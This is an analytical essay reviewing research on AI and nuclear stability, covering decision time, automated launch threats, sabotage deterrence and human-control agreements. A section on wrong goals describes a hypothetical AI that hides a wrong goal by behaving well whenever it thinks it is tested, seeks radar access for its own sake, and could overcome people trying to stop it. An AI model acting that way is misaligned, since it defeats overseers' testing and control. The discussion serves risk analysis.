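In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, doubts that tracking will soon make retaliatory forces vulnerable. An attacker would have to follow every launcher across a large country at once, pass on the locations and strike before the trucks carrying them moved, while the defender tried to hide them. He expects that states will take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces if they are confident they can retaliate. North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted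 to take such risks. He admits that there is hardly any evidence yet on how militaries will use AI in this area.

### Less time to decide

Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that AI is raising the risk of war through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. Singer's concern about speed is that leaders will have less time to respond to an attack, not that computers will launch missiles. AI helps boost-glide weapons steer around sensors and defences, so the defender detects them later. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and choose a response, and Singer thinks these weapons cut that to less than ten.

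A president with eight minutes to decide how to respond to a missile cannot use an explanation that takes 12 minutes to follow. A shorter one might help, especially if officers had studied the system in peacetime, but it would not add to the time before the missile arrives. Horowitz points out that AI might also recognise a launch sooner and so give leaders back some of the lost time. Whether they gain or lose time overall depends on whether weapons or warning systems improve faster.

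Explanations would also do little to address Nye's worry that opposing systems may together produce an outcome neither side foresaw. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped cut the value of American shares by hundreds of billions of dollars in minutes, and a firm could not have predicted this just by understanding its own program. The market recovered, but an army might not recover from a similar failure. Singer expects opposing military AIs to meet for the first time in a real crisis, because no country will reveal its best systems beforehand.

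Geist and Lohn discuss a remedy they call "radical transparency", in which a state gives its adversary a copy of the algorithm that advises it on escalation. The adversary could then find out what would provoke a response instead of guessing. It could also act just short of that point, or look for ways to trick the algorithm. Explicability would matter here, because an adversary with a copy of an opaque network can learn only how it responds to the cases the adversary thinks to try.

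### Threats that work because control is weak

It is hard to credibly threaten a nuclear-armed enemy with nuclear war because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way round this, the "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two mountaineers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, until the other gives in.

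Suppose an invader has seized an island that its owner values at 10, and each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The owner will not believe that the invader would deliberately start such a war over the island. But if the invader puts its forces on hair-trigger alert, so that any resistance carries a 2% risk of accidental war, the owner's expected loss from resisting is 20, twice the value of the island. The invader runs the same risk if the owner resists anyway, so the contest favours the side more willing to take that risk. Unpredictability helps the invader, because an owner who knew that war could not start by accident would have no reason to yield.

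Leaders can also make a threat more believable by giving up the power to withdraw it, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, or Perimeter, partly did this. Once switched on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. Geist and Lohn report that the Soviets considered a fully automatic version but apparently rejected it.

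In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. They asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its forces there with missiles or aircraft. About half read that President Putin would make the final decision, and the rest read that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected an attack. Those who read about the AI system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher on average, and 20% of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% of those who read about Putin.

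A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the sentence about who would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer made a statistically significant difference to people's willingness to defy the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz then put both versions to 117 British members of Parliament, who thought the two threats about equally likely to lead to nuclear use (39.1% with automation and 38.5% without). But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated one.

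The result for politicians is fragile. On the full seven-point scale, the difference was only 0.18 points, and chance would produce one at least that large in the predicted direction about 4% of the time. The result is also puzzling, because someone who cared only about the average risk would respond to both threats the same way. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate for the machine, which nobody can bargain with, or may have thought the machine gave them a better excuse for backing down.

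All the participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that a real government would find such a threat very hard to prove. It would not want to publish the code, and it could get some of the benefit by bluffing. The experiments are therefore modest evidence that leaders have a reason to reduce human control, or at least to pretend they have done so.

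They are not evidence that opacity helps, because the imaginary system followed a rule anyone could understand and the participants knew what would trigger it. An opaque launch system might frighten an enemy into being more cautious, but it might also fire at an enemy who did not know what would trigger it. Explaining the system would reduce that danger. It would not prevent a false alarm like the one Petrov dismissed, and it might make the blackmail more convincing.

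### A prize worth sabotaging

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that the first state to build AI far more capable than people might be able to dominate the others, or might lose control of the AI. They predict that rivals, with reason to fear both outcomes, would sabotage any project that seemed close to success, beginning with espionage and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bombing data centres. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter states from racing for dominance.

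Better explanations would remove only one of the motives for sabotage. If a laboratory could prove that its system would do exactly what the government wanted, rivals could stop worrying about an accident, but they would have more reason to worry about the government, because a dependable system in an enemy's hands may be a greater threat than one that might fail.

One important weakness in the analogy with nuclear deterrence is timing. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. A state would therefore have to judge how close that project was to success, and Singer notes that AI capabilities are much harder to estimate than numbers of ships or warheads. In the 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. A similar mistake about AI could lead a state to bomb a data centre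 that posed no threat. Kissinger and Wiener did not emphasise that opacity contributes to this risk. Outsiders cannot tell what a system can do, and its own engineers may not know either.

Singer thinks leaders believe somebody will win this race outright. Germany built about 59% as many capital ships as Britain between 1908 and 1912 and remained a serious naval power, but leaders today seem to regard being that far behind in AI as intolerable. So far the United States has openly tried to slow China with export controls. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), it took steps in November to tighten them further and to restrict China's use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. These controls are much less aggressive than bombing a rival's computers, so they are evidence of the rivalry but not of the deterrence that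 Hendrycks and his co-authors predict.

### Wrong goals or opaque means?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers cannot be sure which goal a system has learned, because many different goals could produce the behaviour that training rewards. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because energy helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce. People later invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently capable machine might pursue something equally far from what its makers intended, and they expect it to destroy humanity in the process.

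The opacity argument applies even to a system with the right goal, because such a system can still choose a bad plan. In practice, officers may be unable to tell whether a system has the wrong goal or a bad plan. Suppose an AI military adviser asks for direct access to the radar network during a crisis, explaining that this would improve its forecasts. Access may be a sound means to its assigned goal, the system may be mistaken about what would help, or training may have led it to pursue access for its own sake. It could make the same request and give the same reason in all three cases.

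Tests separate some of these possibilities much better than others. A well-meaning system that gives a bad plan in one case out of 20 has only about a 0.6% chance of passing 100 independent tests in a row. A system with the wrong goal will pass all 100 if it behaves well whenever it thinks someone is testing it. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence against incompetence but no evidence against this kind of deception.

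GPT-5.2's escalation under deadlines in Payne's war games shows how hard it is to interpret a change in behaviour. Someone worried about hidden goals could say that the model had waited for the right time to act on one, but it may just have been trying to win, which was the game's objective.

Which precautions make sense depends on whether the danger is a bad plan or a wrong goal. Giving a system more authority gradually as it succeeds is a good precaution against bad plans, but if the system has the wrong goal and can hide it, this policy rewards it for waiting. Starting with reversible steps also helps against bad plans, but less against a system that uses each step to gain influence.

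Reliable access to a system's real goals would help with both problems. Engineers could refuse to release a machine that had the wrong goals, and officers could better judge why it had requested the radar. But engineers who found a wrong goal might still not know how to train the right one, and a rival might release its own system regardless. If the machine were already running and had become more capable than its operators, the discovery might come too late, much as Wiener feared.

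Besides opacity, Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of extinction requires that the system have stable goals of its own, that these goals conflict with human survival, and that the system be able to overcome the people who try to stop it. The case for caution about irreversible military advice requires none of these additional assumptions, so rejecting the prediction is no reason to reject that caution.

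### Institutions that are slow to delegate

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) think such fears rest on a mistaken view of how technology spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* they compare AI to electricity, which changed the world over decades as owners reorganised their factories around it. A hospital or a bank takes years to find out where it can use a model safely, even if models improve quickly. Regulation and liability slow adoption further where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control through familiar methods such as audits, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs.

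One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a commercial tool that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It performed much worse in hospitals than in its developer's tests. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had found without it. An explanation of its predictions could have exposed the mistake. But explanations could also make hospitals adopt other tools faster, which would remove some of the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

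They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. If they are right, Hill and Blair's dilemma is much weaker, because a commander who rejects the machine's advice gives up little. But people could still trust a bad forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so applying their argument to war is an extrapolation. Singer offers some support for it, arguing that political leaders are very confident in their own judgment and do not want to give up their most important decision. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none for a system to make nuclear decisions. Horowitz adds that armed forces test their weapons and want to control them.

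However, an institution can be very slow to delegate a decision formally while its staff delegate much of the work that informs it. In the Chinese ship incident, one analyst could use a chatbot without the Pentagon deciding that chatbots should assess such evidence.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

People who disagree about nearly everything else in this debate agree that a machine should not decide to launch nuclear weapons. A false alarm, a hidden goal or an opaque mistake could kill millions, and no later correction would help. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as anyone knew, President Trump had not rescinded this agreement.

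Trump and Xi seem to have gone further in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both sides had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This covers more than nuclear weapons but is much less exact, and it rests on Bessent's account. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will work. Regular talks may give them a place to do so. Berkowitz (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that they had agreed to hold a regular "super intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's term for AI.

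Singer cites Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025, which calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had already promised this for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". Britain and France have also made public commitments. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, note that Russia has not, although it inherited the Dead Hand.

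Singer thinks Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would ever have considered giving up the decision. That is probably true of a leader who expects to be alive and in charge, but it is less convincing for retaliation after an attack that has killed the leadership, the situation the Dead Hand was built for. Two American writers have proposed a similar system for the United States. A public promise is most useful in that case, because a frightened government might otherwise be tempted to give up the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz want a binding treaty, though they concede it may be impossible to verify.

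The main objection is that a leader can keep every one of these promises and still depend on a machine. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls human control necessary but insufficient, because AI may shape both the information leaders see and the options they consider. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warned that AI systems which support decisions create new routes to nuclear escalation. Suppose software merges the readings from every satellite and radar, reports an attack with 97% confidence and lists three ways to retaliate, and the president has eight minutes to decide. The president makes the decision, but may have no way to learn that one sensor's readings conflicted with the rest or that the software left out the option of waiting.

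The 2022 review's promise to keep people involved in "informing" the president partly answers this objection. This answer would be stronger if officers had to report what each sensor showed before any AI combined the readings. Software that can explain its output would also help by revealing that a radar had detected nothing, though it would help less if the president had no time to ask.

Kimball wants nuclear powers to report on how they use AI in nuclear operations, allow independent audits and move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Giving up prompt retaliation would do the most to ease the problem of opacity, because people would have time to check a warning or a plan. But leaders will accept the delay only if they believe enough of their weapons would survive an attack, and AI that seems able to find submarines and mobile launchers makes that harder to believe.
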